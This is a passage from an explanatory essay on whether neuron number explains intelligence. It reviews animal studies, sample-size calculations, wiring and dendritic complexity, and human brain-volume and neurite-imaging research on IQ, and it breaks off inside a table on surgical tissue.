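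Studies that use brain size as a substitute for neuron number can mislead if the two are only loosely related within a species. A correlation between brain size and test scores may then have little to do with neuron number, and finding no correlation doesn't show that neuron number is unimportant.

In *The relationship between the number of neurons and behavioral performance in Swiss mice* (2020), Neves and colleagues examined neuron number and behaviour directly. Caspar and colleagues cite the study as failing to find the effect reported in guppies, and call the evidence within species equivocal. Herculano-Houzel was a co-author of the mouse study, so hostility to the theory is unlikely to explain the result.

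How strongly a null result counts against the theory depends on the number of animals tested. The table shows what four studies that counted neurons in individual animals could have revealed, given their sample sizes, about a link between neuron counts and test scores if the researchers had also tested every animal once.

| Animals | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 | Largest true correlation compatible with finding zero |
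|---|---|---|
| 19 (mice) | 24% | 0.45 |
| 53 (guppies) | 59% | 0.27 |
| 66 (chickens) | 69% | 0.24 |
| 80 (tilapia) | 78% | 0.22 |

With 19 mice, a study would fail to detect a correlation of 0.3 about three times out of four. A null result from a sample that small would be evidence against a very strong effect of neuron number, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

Neuron counts also vary between studies. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million neurons in C57BL/6 mice, a common inbred strain, compared with about 70 million in earlier work on Swiss mice, and suggests that strains may differ considerably. But the 19 Swiss mice averaged only about 50 million, including the olfactory bulbs, so two counts of Swiss mice differ by as much as the two strains were supposed to. Researchers relating neuron number to behaviour should count all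 their animals in one laboratory, with the same batch of antibody if possible.

Mice can also differ in ability for reasons unrelated to their total number of neurons. *Why Some Mice Are Smarter than Others* (Bonds, Tunc-Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) found wide differences in memory among C57BL/6 mice, which are almost genetically identical. Mice with less signalling by bone morphogenetic protein (BMP) in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, had better recognition memory. Infusing a BMP blocker into the brain improved performance and infusing a form of BMP impaired it, which is good evidence that BMP has a causal effect. This doesn't entirely rule out an effect of neuron number, because BMP also limits the birth of new neurons in this region.

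### Adding neurons

A few experiments have come closer to changing neuron number directly. Fang and Yuste (2017) studied mice that produced moderately more cortical neurons than usual before birth. In the primary visual cortex, groups of neurons that fired together were more distinct from one another, and the mice were better at telling apart lines at different angles. This supports a causal effect of neuron number on perception, but a mouse that sees angles more precisely is not necessarily better at solving problems.

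*Conditional deletion of MAD2B in forebrain neurons enhances hippocampus-dependent learning and memory* (2022) describes mice that lacked the MAD2B gene in their forebrain neurons. These mice learned better than normal mice in tasks that depend on the hippocampus, and had more neurons in the cortex and in one part of the hippocampus. But the neuron counts came from only four mice per group, and the missing gene may have changed how the neurons worked as well as how many there were.

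Breeding for a different trait raises a similar problem. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (2025) reports that mice bred for a high resting metabolic rate did better in two learning tasks. These mice had more densely packed neurons in the hippocampus and more dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form. Most of these differences were close to the threshold of statistical significance. The mice also had more of an enzyme that cells use to produce energy, so their neurons may have been better supplied with energy as well as more densely packed.

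Newts with three sets of chromosomes instead of two have larger cells, so their brains have normal mass but fewer neurons. In 1955 Gerhard Fankhauser and colleagues reported that these newts learned a maze less well than normal ones. The neuron hypothesis predicts this result, and brain mass cannot explain it. However, the lower number of neurons may not be the cause, because the extra chromosomes enlarge cells throughout the body and larger neurons may work differently.

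### Fish in crowded tanks

Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, obtained a much wider range of neuron numbers without breeding. Mozambique tilapia keep growing and producing neurons as adults, and they grow more slowly when crowded. The team mixed young from four clutches, put groups of 15, 30, 60 or 120 into tanks of the same size, and gave them as much food as they wanted. They examined ten fish from each tank after five months and another ten after 12 months.

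The 80 fish weighed 0.1 to 33.5 grams and had 0.6 to 16.4 million neurons, a 28-fold range. Fish from less crowded tanks had larger bodies, larger brains and more neurons. Across the whole sample, body size accounted for about 90% of the variation in neuron number. But among fish of the same age in the same tank, larger fish had larger brains but not more neurons. Teles and colleagues note that brain size and neuron number are also not linked in mice or in a group of 66 chickens.

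Growth rate also changed the relation between brain mass and neurons. Fish that grew to about 3.5 centimetres in five months in an uncrowded tank had brains twice as heavy as those of fish that took 12 months to reach that length in a crowded one, but about the same number of neurons. Comparing only brain mass would wrongly suggest that the fast-growing fish had a large advantage.

The team suggests that crowding causes stress, which slows the production of neurons, and that similar changes in living conditions might explain how species came to have different brains. The experiment can't establish that much. It used only one tank for each level of crowding, so a fault in one tank would look like an effect of crowding. The team also replaced the ten five-month-old fish it removed from the least crowded tank with some of the largest fish from two other tanks, so some of the difference at 12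 months may come from which fish it moved.

The absence of a link within tanks is also uncertain, because a test on ten fish would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time. Teles and colleagues reply that their groups were large enough to show that bigger fish have bigger brains, but that link may be stronger and so easier to detect. They also found that fish with more neurons in a brain region had denser neurons there, and they take this as evidence that neuron number varies independently of mass. But they calculated density by dividing the number by the mass, so a count that is 10% too high makes density 10% too high. Counting errors could therefore produce the same pattern.

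Brain mass accounted for 47% of the variation in the guppies' neuron number, which seems to conflict with this. But that sample combined lines bred for large brains with lines bred for small ones, which exaggerates the range of brain sizes and strengthens the correlation. Nobody gave the tilapia cognitive tests. If fish from uncrowded tanks did score better, the cause could be less stress rather than more neurons.

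### Dog breeds

Dogs differ in size more than almost any other species, and owners are willing to test them. In *Absolute brain size predicts dog breed differences in executive function* (2019), Daniel Horschler and colleagues used test results from more than 7,000 purebred dogs of 74 breeds. Breeds with larger brains did better in tests of short-term memory and self-control, even after the researchers corrected for how closely the breeds were related. Other abilities weren't consistently related to brain size, so the result doesn't suggest that large dogs are more intelligent in general.

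The team estimated the brain weights instead of measuring them. Owners may also train large dogs more carefully because large dogs cause more trouble when they misbehave, and this training could partly explain the better self-control of large breeds.

Few neuron counts exist for particular breeds, so they can't yet settle the question. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells* gives 623 million cortical neurons for one golden retriever. The study it describes averaged about 530 million across two dogs, so the other, a smaller mixed-breed dog, must have had about 440 million. Esteves (2006), in *Análise comparativa do número de corpos de neurônios*, counted neuron cell bodies in parts of the cortex in boxers, Dobermanns and Rottweilers, and Esteves, Prada and Carvalho did the same in ten mixed-breed dogs. Counts from tissue samples show how neurons are distributed, but calculating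 a total for each breed also requires the volume of the whole cortex.

### How large a study would need to be

The most useful next step would be to test guppies individually and then count the neurons in the same fish. Marhounová and colleagues compared their counts with earlier tests of other fish from the same lines. If neurons are responsible for the large-brained lines' better scores, fish with more neurons should also do better within each line, on several different tasks and after allowing for brain mass. If the large-brained lines still did better but neuron number did not predict scores within any line, some other effect of selection would be a more likely cause.

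For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual significance threshold, the number of animals is approximately

n = (2.8 ÷ arctanh r)² + 3

This gives 85 animals for a correlation of 0.3 and 783 for a correlation of 0.1. Real studies need more, because errors in counting and testing weaken the correlation. Suppose 80% of the variation in neuron counts and half the variation in test scores is real, and the rest is noise. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as

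0.3 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.19

and the study would need about 215 fish. Separating the effect of neuron number from that of brain mass would almost double this, to about 400, if the two were as closely related as in the guppy sample. A null result from 400 fish would be strong evidence against an effect of that size.

Experiments that alter neuron number would need fewer animals if they changed it more. Raising neuron number by two standard deviations instead of one would double the expected difference in scores and cut the number of animals needed per group from about 175 to 44. Researchers would also have to show that the treatment had not altered the neurons' size, wiring or energy supply.

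## What wiring, density and cell structure add to neuron number

Two brains with the same number of neurons can differ in how far their signals travel, how many synapses each neuron has and what each neuron does with its input. These differences might explain why ranking animals by neuron number misplaces some of them. How much an extra neuron helps depends on these differences and on why extra neurons would help at all.

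### Why more neurons might help

Wiring most obviously adds storage. In a classic model of memory, a network in which every unit connects to every other can store about 0.14 random patterns per unit before the patterns start to blur together, so 1,000 units can store about 140. If each unit connects to only some of the others, as neurons do, the limit depends on the number of connections per unit instead. A brain that gained neurons but no extra synapses per neuron might therefore store larger patterns without storing more of them.

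Storage explains memory better than it explains reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* points out that practising thousands of matrix puzzles helps only a little, and that someone with a talent for them will still beat a person who has seen far more. The post speculates that brains have more concepts to represent than neurons to represent them with, so each neuron takes part in many concepts and the concepts interfere with one another.

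More neurons would reduce the interference. If each concept is a random pattern of activity across N neurons, the correlation between two unrelated patterns is typically about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. With less interference, a person might try more solutions before losing track of the problem.

Extra neurons can also average out noise, as Chittka and Niven argued, or specialise in narrower jobs. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* adds that signals in a larger brain have more possible routes, so each carries more information and neurons can fire less often.

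Astral Codex Ten also notes that artificial networks tend to perform better as they get larger. The comparison with neuron number is loose, because developers usually measure an artificial network's size by its parameters, and most of these are connection strengths, which resemble synapses more than neurons.

### Distance and speed

By 2016 Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke had developed their 2005 argument about neuron number and conduction speed into a broader idea, information processing capacity, which depends on four things:

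- the number of neurons in the cortex
- the distance between neurons, which is shorter when they are packed more densely
- the speed at which axons conduct signals, which is higher when they have a thicker sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator
- the time a signal takes to cross a synapse, which seems to be about the same in all mammals

Elephants and whales seem to have about as many cortical neurons as great apes, but Dicke and Roth consider them only modestly intelligent. Capuchins have only about a billion cortical neurons, yet they match great apes on some tests. To explain both cases, Dicke and Roth argue that elephants and whales have slow brains because their neurons are sparse and their myelin is thin, while capuchins have dense neurons and fast axons.

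The delay on a single connection is easy to work out:

delay = distance ÷ velocity

Suppose a signal crosses 6 centimetres of a capuchin-sized brain at 10 metres per second, and another crosses 25 centimetres of an elephant-sized brain at 5 metres per second. (The distances are rough and the velocities are invented.) The first signal takes 6 milliseconds and the second takes 50. If solving a problem took ten round trips between the two ends of the brain, conduction would take 0.12 seconds in the capuchin and 1 second in the elephant.

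An elephant could make up for the distance with faster axons, but these take up a lot of space. Signal speed in a myelinated axon is roughly proportional to the axon's diameter, so doubling the speed quadruples the cross-section. Elephants don't seem to compensate fully even in their legs. *BIGGER ISN'T ALWAYS BETTER* reports that signals in a leg nerve travelled just under twice as fast in an Asian elephant as in least shrews. Wack (2026) argues that white matter grows disproportionately as brains get larger, and that human neurons save energy for it by having unusually few ion channels, the pores through which electrical signals flow. However, this proposal rests on a comparison of ten species in which humans were the only exception.

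Low neuron density slows a brain mainly by making the whole brain larger, because the extra distance between neighbouring neurons adds little delay. In 1987, Herbert Haug measured 25,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in the cortex of people and gorillas, and 6,000 to 7,000 in that of whales and elephants. The distance between neighbours depends on the cube root of density, so a fourfold difference in density puts neurons only about 1.6 times as far apart, at 54 micrometres instead of 33. Even in a slow axon that conducts at half a metre per second, the extra distance adds only 0.04 milliseconds, while crossing a synapse takes around a millisecond.

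Dicke and Roth describe information processing capacity without giving a formula, which makes the idea hard to test. The simplest formula would multiply the number of neurons by conduction velocity and divide by distance. A gorilla's brain weighs about seven times as much as a capuchin's, so it is about 1.9 times as long. By Roth and Dicke's figures, the gorilla has six times as many cortical neurons (4.3 billion against 0.72 billion). If their axons are equally fast, the gorilla's capacity is still about three times the capuchin's, even though the capuchin's paths are shorter.

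The elephant fits better, but Dicke and Roth already knew that elephants and whales were exceptions when they added speed to neuron number. Their ranking of species by intelligence relies heavily on expert opinion. Part of the evidence against elephant intelligence is that captive elephants failed to learn to pull in food with a stick, which may be an awkward task for an animal that both smells and grasps with its trunk.

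### Quick decisions in crows

In October 2026, Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder of the University of Tübingen reported in *Science* that crows decide quickly, as we would expect if small, dense brains are fast. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover Crows Make Decisions Twice As Fast as Humans* (2026) describes how two carrion crows watched moving dots on a touchscreen and pecked a target on the left or right to show which way most of the dots were moving. Their decisions took 235 milliseconds on average. The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026) reports that this is twice as fast as primates, including people.

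The crows were right almost every time when the direction was clear. On the hardest displays, where only 3% of the dots moved together, they were right 56 to 57% of the time, according to Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026). The team also recorded from 248 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, the associative region at the back of the bird pallium. Activity there began to differ between leftward and rightward motion 70 milliseconds after the dots appeared, then built up until it reached a threshold. Researchers had seen the same kind of build-up in primates, but Schmidbauer (2026) notes in *Neurons in the crow NCL accumulate evidence during rapid decision-making* that it was unclear how a brain without a layered cortex would do this.

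Short paths probably explain little of the 235-millisecond difference between the crow and the macaque. Suppose a signal travels 3 centimetres in a crow's brain and 8 in a macaque's, at 5 metres per second in both. Each crossing would take 10 milliseconds less in the crow, so the signal would have to cross the brain more than 20 times to account for the difference.

The crows may also have required less evidence before deciding. In the simplest model of this kind of decision, decision time on very hard displays grows with the square of the evidence required, while the log odds of being right grow only in proportion to it. An animal that was right 60% of the time could halve its decision time by requiring 29% less evidence and still be right 57% of the time. The crows' accuracy on the hardest displays is therefore compatible with their brains being no faster than monkeys' brains, if the crows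 required less evidence.

A lower threshold would not make the first signal appear sooner, though. When Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen recorded from the parietal cortex of monkeys during a similar task in 2002, the corresponding signal took about 200 milliseconds to appear. Some of the crows' speed therefore probably comes from faster processing before the evidence starts to build up. Nieder suggests that flying and foraging may favour quick decisions. But the study tested only two birds, on a task that involves no reasoning, so it doesn't show that speed makes crows clever.

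### The cost of tight packing

Packing neurons tightly leaves less room for each one. At the marmoset's density of about 75,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, each neuron has about 13,000 cubic micrometres of cortex, including its share of blood vessels and glia. At the human density, each has about 36,000. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, most of the cortex's volume is axons and dendrites, so a neuron with more room can have longer dendrites and more synapses.

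The same review reports that neuron density falls as a child's brain develops, because dendrites grow and the cortex expands. This takes longer in frontal areas than in visual ones. Children get much better at reasoning over the same years. The falling density may not cause the improvement, since many other things change too, but it clearly doesn't prevent it. So Bryer and colleagues' finding that species with higher neuron density judge quantities more precisely is a poor reason to think that higher density is always better.

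In the prefrontal cortex, a low density of neurons can go with many connections. In 2001 Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues compared area 10, at the front of the brain, in people and apes. Area 10 takes up a larger share of the brain in people than in apes, and its upper layers have more space between cell bodies for connections. In the same year, Guy Elston and colleagues counted dendritic spines, where most excitatory synapses form, on pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. The lower dendrites of a typical prefrontal pyramidal neuron had about 15,000 spines in people, 9,000 in macaques and 4,000 in marmosets.

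In 2016 Mariana Gabi and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, used the isotropic fractionator to test whether people have an unusually large share of their cortical neurons in the prefrontal cortex. They found that the share is about 8% in both people and other primates. They counted everything in front of the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, as prefrontal. This boundary is crude, and anatomists who draw it differently have found that the prefrontal cortex takes up a larger share of cortical volume in people than in monkeys. Both results could be right, because a region with sparse neurons can take up a larger share of the volume without having a larger share of the neurons.

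People have many more prefrontal neurons than macaques, even though the prefrontal share of cortical neurons is the same. Eight per cent of a person's 16.3 billion cortical neurons is 1.3 billion, while 8% of a macaque's 1.7 billion is about 140 million. That is between nine and ten times as many neurons, but if Elston's cells were typical, a person would have about 16 times as many prefrontal spines. Counting neurons alone would then understate how much larger the human network is. The figure of 16 is a rough guess, because Elston's team measured only part of the dendrites of one type of cell.

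### Wiring in different species

Whole-brain scans don't show a simple link between more synapses per neuron and a better-connected brain. In 2020 Yaniv Assaf and colleagues scanned the brains of 123 mammal species with diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of axons by following the movement of water along them. The number of steps needed to get from one part of the network to another was about the same in small and large brains, so by this measure a person's brain is no better connected than a mouse's. Species with fewer connections between the hemispheres tended to have more within each hemisphere.

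Birds have a similar layout. Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013), in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, combined four decades of studies that traced connections in pigeon brains. They divided one side of the forebrain into 52 regions and found evidence of 344 connections between them, 13% of those possible. Regions that shared a neighbour were often connected to each other, and a signal could still get from any region to any other in 2.4 steps on average.

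Network scientists call this a small-world network. In pigeons, as in cats and macaques, much of the traffic between brain regions has to pass through a few hubs. One of the pigeon's hubs is the nidopallium caudolaterale. The map records only whether a connection exists, not how strong it is. Still, a layout that pigeons share with macaques can't explain why macaques and crows do better than pigeons on many tests.

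The remaining species differences are in particular connections. In 2019 Dirk Jan Ardesch and colleagues compared diffusion MRI scans of 57 people and 20 chimpanzees. The connections they found only in people mainly linked association areas that combine information from several senses, and some belonged to pathways used in language. These connections also contributed more than most to linking the human network together. This fits the idea that association areas matter most for cognitive ability. But diffusion MRI can miss bundles of axons that cross or bend sharply, so a connection that seems absent in chimpanzees may be present but harder to detect.

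Electron microscopes can show individual synapses, though only in tiny samples. Sahil Loomba and colleagues used them in 2022 to compare cortex from mice, macaques and people. Interneurons, which mostly inhibit nearby cells, were about two and a half times as common in people as in mice. Many of the additional connections ran from one interneuron to another, and human pyramidal neurons did not receive much more inhibition than those in mice. Nobody yet knows what this expanded network does, but it may help sustain a pattern of activity for longer, which would be useful for working memory.

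*Of mice and men* reconstructed the upper layers of mouse and human cortex on a computer. The human neurons were much further apart than the mouse neurons, yet they formed more and larger groups in which every neuron connects to every other. Neither the number nor the size of the neurons could account for this. The best explanation was that human pyramidal neurons have more dendritic branches close to the cell body. However, the model's connections were inferred from the shapes of cells, and neurons close enough to connect do not always do so.

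### How complex a single neuron is

Branching dendrites may also let a neuron do more than add up its inputs. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* published a study that measures this by how hard it is for an artificial network to imitate a neuron. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the preprint of that study, explain their method:

1. They took the shapes of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal neurons and built a detailed electrical model of each.
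2. They sent random signals to synapses all over the model's dendrites, at rates that made it fire about once a second.
3. They trained an artificial network with three layers of 128 units to predict, for every millisecond, whether the model would fire.
4. They scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the network gives a higher rating to a random millisecond in which the model fired than to one in which it did not. A perfect network scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.
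5. They converted the score into a functional complexity index (FCI), which is higher for neurons that are harder to imitate:

FCI = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. The team's data page, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists all 24 values, and the lowest human value (0.31) is above the highest rat value (0.25). Training a new network on the same neuron usually changed its index by only a few hundredths, so random variation in training can't explain the gap between human and rat neurons.

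The difference looks smaller in the AUC scores, before conversion to the index. An index of 0.38 corresponds to an AUC of 0.994, and an index of 0.22 to 0.997. A small artificial network could therefore imitate both kinds of neuron very well, although it fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much for the human ones.

Aizenbud and colleagues found two main reasons for the gap. The first is the size and shape of the dendrites. Their total surface area accounted for 74% of the variation in the index, but the cells came from only two species, so area may partly reflect other differences between rats and people. The second is a type of receptor at the synapses, the NMDA receptor, which passes more current when the dendrite around it is already active. In a model of one human branch, the response rose steeply once about 35 human-type synapses were active together, but rose steadily with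 rat-type synapses. A human branch may therefore respond to a particular combination of signals, almost like a small neuron. When the team gave all 24 cells rat-type synapses, the gap between the species shrank but did not disappear.

Some of the gap may arise because most of the rat neurons were reconstructed from the cortex of juvenile rats, whose dendrites may not have been fully grown. The human synapse properties came from a 2018 study, and the preprint cites later work that disagrees with it about the receptors. The models also left out the sodium and calcium channels that help dendrites process signals, which may work differently in people.

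A Hebrew University press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, says that human neurons perform more complex computations than those of other mammals, but the study it describes compared them only with rat neurons. If large dendrites make a neuron complex, the large neurons of giraffes and whales might score as high as ours. Elephants would be an especially good test because, as McMurray (2021) reports in *The Elephant's Special Neurons*, their pyramidal neurons have the same total length of dendrite as those of primates, but spread over a few long branches. Aizenbud and colleagues found that complexity depends on how dendrites branch as well as on their size, so elephant neurons might score lower than human ones.

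There is also evidence that neurons do not use much of this complexity. Lynn (2026), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, analysed neural activity from several species and brain regions. Most of the variation fitted a model in which each input has a separate effect and combinations of inputs add nothing. This is compatible with the findings of Aizenbud and colleagues, who tested what a neuron could do with random input across its whole dendritic tree. In a living animal, 35 synapses on the same branch may rarely be active together. If so, the extra complexity of human neurons may make little difference to behaviour most of the time.

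### From cell models to behaviour

None of these cell models solves a problem or controls an animal, so they can't show that complex neurons make anyone more intelligent. A neuron that responded to thousands of arbitrary combinations of signals would be hard to imitate and so get a high score, even if those responses were useless to any brain. Among people, *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* links more extensive dendrites with higher IQ, while *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, an imaging study, links sparser dendrites with higher intelligence test scores.

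To connect cells with behaviour, researchers need to know how many simple neurons a complex one can replace. In *On the trade-off between single-neuron complexity and network size*, Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2012) asked whether a small network of complex neurons could do the work of a large network of simple ones. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of network on the same reasoning task, with the same total number of adjustable connections. If the network of complex units learned faster or coped better with new problems, the complexity would be useful. If the two performed equally well, the number of connections would probably matter more than how they are divided among neurons.

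Whether a large neuron can do the work of several small ones affects every comparison between species with different neuron densities. A young giraffe has about as many cortical neurons as a rhesus macaque, but the giraffe's are probably larger and take up much more tissue. If larger neurons can do more, equal counts understate the giraffe's capacity. If they can't, most of the extra tissue may add little to its ability to solve problems.

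## Brain size, cell structure and intelligence in people

Nobody can count the neurons in a living person's brain, because both counting methods need the tissue. To compare neuron number with intelligence directly, researchers need donated brains from people who took an intelligence test while alive, and these are hard to get. A 2006 study by Sandra Witelson and colleagues came close to this comparison, but it used brain volume rather than neuron number. The team tested 100 people with cancer and measured their brains after death. In women and right-handed men, the volume of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, accounted for about 36% of the variance in verbal ability. This is far more than scans of living people suggest, perhaps because the team divided the 100 people into small groups by sex and handedness.

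Most of the other evidence comes from brain scans and from small pieces of cortex that surgeons remove to reach diseased tissue underneath. Scans measure volume well but can't show single neurons. Surgical tissue shows neurons in detail, but only a few cells from each of a small number of patients.

### Brain volume and IQ

In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of brain volume and intelligence and found an average correlation of 0.24. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* compares this with 0.33 in an earlier survey by Michael McDaniel. If the correlation is 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ, and people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score 3.6 points higher on average. The larger-brained of two randomly chosen people would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time. *Assessing Relevance of External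 Cognitive Measures* also cites Einstein's small brain as evidence against the idea that size matters, but a correlation this weak is consistent with many such cases.

Early studies probably exaggerated the link between brain size and intelligence. In a study of 30 people, a correlation has to exceed 0.36 to be statistically significant. If researchers published only significant results, every published study of that size would report a correlation above 0.36, even if the true one were 0.24. Pietschnig's team found signs that researchers had often left weak correlations out of their papers. In 2022 the team analysed data on more than 26,000 people in many ways. Most reasonable choices of method gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37.

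UK Biobank, a health study that has scanned tens of thousands of volunteers, largely avoids this problem. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues analysed 13,608 of its participants, following a plan they had registered in advance. Brain volume correlated with reasoning scores at 0.19 after they allowed for age, sex, height and social background. The reasoning test lasts only two minutes, so its scores are noisy. If 65% of the variation in scores is real, the correlation with true ability would be

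0.19 ÷ √0.65 ≈ 0.24

which matches Pietschnig's figure. Simon Cox and colleagues combined several tests from about 29,000 participants in the same study and found 0.28. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argue that the true value in healthy adults is closer to 0.4, because poor tests hide part of the link. The Biobank results suggest that this is too high.

Differences between families, such as wealth or diet, could produce the correlation between brain size and intelligence, but comparing siblings removes them. A 2000 study of 36 pairs of sisters found that the sister with the larger brain did not tend to score higher, but the study was too small to detect a weak effect. In 2019 James Lee and colleagues compared siblings among 1,022 young adults and found a correlation of 0.18 within families, after correcting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people, they used head circumference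 instead of a brain scan and found a correlation of 0.19.

These results are good evidence that family background doesn't explain the whole link. But siblings differ in their genes, their illnesses and their mother's health during pregnancy, and any of these could affect both brain size and test scores.

Intelligence might also affect the brain. In 2013 Sherif Karama and colleagues compared cortical thickness in people in their seventies with their IQ at age 11. Childhood IQ accounted for most of the link between cognitive ability and cortical thickness in old age. A thick cortex may have made these people more intelligent as children. Alternatively, according to Discover, the more intelligent ones might have taken better care of their brains over the next 60 years.

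### From brain volume to neuron number

Brain size is a rough proxy for neuron number. In 1997, Pakkenberg and Gundersen counted neocortical neurons in 94 Danish brains and found a correlation of 0.56 between the two, so brain size accounts for about 31% of the variance in neuron number.

This figure gives a rough idea of how strongly neuron number might correlate with IQ. Suppose larger brains go with higher scores only because they contain more neurons. The correlation between neuron number and IQ would then have to be stronger than the one for volume:

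0.24 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.43

Suppose instead that the link depends on volume itself, or on something else that goes with volume, such as the number of synapses. Neuron number would then correlate with IQ only because it correlates with volume:

0.24 × 0.56 ≈ 0.13

The true correlation could be higher or lower than either figure, because the two measured correlations are mathematically compatible with anything from −0.67 to 0.94. Studies of brain volume therefore can't settle the question, but a post-mortem study might not need to be very large. About 40 brains from people who had taken intelligence tests would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43, though detecting one of 0.13 would take more than 400.

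### Men, women and neuron number

The men in the Danish sample averaged about four billion more neocortical neurons than the women, yet *Fronto parietal gray matter and white matter efficiency* describes sex differences in overall intelligence as minimal. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that neuron number determines intelligence.

Men and women overlap a great deal in neuron number, which is partly why the mismatch is less striking than it looks. Walløe and colleagues report individual neuron counts from 14.7 to 32.0 billion. In a sample of 94 people, the range usually covers about five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is around 3.5 billion neurons, and the average man has roughly one standard deviation more than the average woman. A correlation of 0.13 between neuron number and IQ would predict a gap of about two IQ points, while a correlation of 0.43 would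 predict six or more.

*Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* reports that, in a sample of adults with an average age of about 64, men scored 0.12 standard deviations (1.8 IQ points) higher than women, although the surface area of their cortex was 1.27 standard deviations larger. This comparison counts against the higher correlation, because a gap of six points would be hard to miss, while a gap of two would be easy to miss. However, developers of IQ tests have often balanced the questions to avoid favouring either sex, so equal averages are limited evidence. Men and women also differ in other ways that might offset a difference in neuron number, so neuron number could be linked to intelligence within each sex without producing a gap between them.

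Walløe and colleagues report that body size had no influence on neuron number once sex and age were taken into account. This is evidence against the most obvious explanation for men's extra neurons, which is that men, like large animals, need them to control larger bodies. They also report that men and women with brains of equal size have similar numbers of neurons.

Another possibility is that women's neurons are more densely packed. In 1995 Witelson and colleagues found 11% more neurons per unit volume in women in one part of the temporal lobe, but they studied only five women and four men. In the Danish counts, men had the higher density in the temporal lobe, with 59.8 million neurons per cubic centimetre compared with 51.0 million in women. Across the neocortex, density did not depend on sex. Women might also have more efficient connections between brain regions, which is assessed with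 network measures rather than neuron counts.

### Scanning for dendrites

Neurons are too small for a scanner to count, but it can estimate how much of the cortex their branches fill. Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences*, used a method called neurite orientation dispersion and density imaging (NODDI). Neurites are axons and dendrites. The scanner records how water moves in many directions, and a model divides the signal from each small cube of tissue into three parts:

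- water inside neurites, which moves easily along them but hardly at all across them
- water outside neurites, which has to move around them
- water in fluid-filled spaces, which moves equally in all directions

The model then gives two main measures. Neurite density is the share of the tissue, excluding free fluid, that lies inside neurites. Orientation dispersion is low when the neurites run parallel and high when they spread in many directions, as dendrite branches do.

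Neurite density differs from neuron density, because a cube with a few large neurons could have the same value as a cube with many small ones. The method also can't distinguish axons from dendrites, and it assumes that water moves at the same speed inside all neurites and doesn't leak out. Genç and colleagues cite studies that checked the measures against stained tissue from rats, ferrets and the human spinal cord. The spinal cord is a poor substitute for the human cortex, where dendrites spread in much more complicated ways.

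Genç and colleagues compared the scans with scores on matrix-reasoning tests in two groups of young adults. The second group came from the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study. The table gives the correlations, corrected for age and sex.

| Measure in the cortex | 259 people | 498 people |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Neurite density | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Orientation dispersion | −0.21 | −0.15 |

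In a study by Genç and colleagues, people with a larger cortex did better on an intelligence test, but so did people whose cortex was less densely filled with neurites. The researchers suggest that intelligent people have sparse circuits that solve problems with less activity. This fits a small study from the 1980s, in which the brains of people who scored higher on Raven's matrices used less energy during the test.

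The replication makes the result more credible, but neurite density accounts for only 1 to 2% of the variance in scores. In an analysis that included all the measures at once, density still predicted scores in both groups, but orientation dispersion did so only in the smaller one. The scans can't show why a person's cortex has sparse neurites. The person may have lost unneeded branches during development, or may have larger neurons that are further apart.

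Later studies have had mixed results. Brito, Cabeen and Laidlaw (2025), in *General Microstructure Factor Analysis of Diffusion MRI in Gray-Matter Predicts Cognitive Scores*, report that measures summarising neurites across the whole cortex help predict cognitive performance. They also used Human Connectome Project data, so this is not an independent test. In white matter, *The latent organization of white matter microstructure and its relation to fluid* found no significant link between neurite density and reasoning ability, although people with more myelin did better. Genç and colleagues had also found no link with neurite density in white matter.

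The relationship may differ between men and women. *Brain microstructure mediates sex-specific patterns of cognitive aging* analysed the sexes separately, using a related scanning method and several tests of memory and thinking. Neurite density in the cortex had little relation to performance in either sex, except that men with higher density recalled pictures better, the opposite of what Genç's result would suggest. This could be chance, since the study compared many brain measures with many test scores. The study was also about cognitive ageing, and neurite density might reflect how efficiently the brain is wired at 25 but how well neurons have survived at 75.

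### Living neurons from surgery

Surgeons treating epilepsy or a tumour deep in the temporal lobe often have to remove healthy cortex above it. Researchers in Amsterdam kept some of this tissue alive for *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, a 2018 study by Natalia Goriounova and colleagues. The patients had taken an IQ test shortly before surgery. The tissue reached the laboratory within 15 minutes. There, the team recorded electrical pulses (spikes) from pyramidal neurons and filled the cells with a stain to trace their dendrites. The people who measured the cells didn't know the patients' scores.

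The study included 46 patients, but not every patient provided every measurement.

| Measure in the temporal cortex | Patients | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness, from a scan | 35 | 0.36 |
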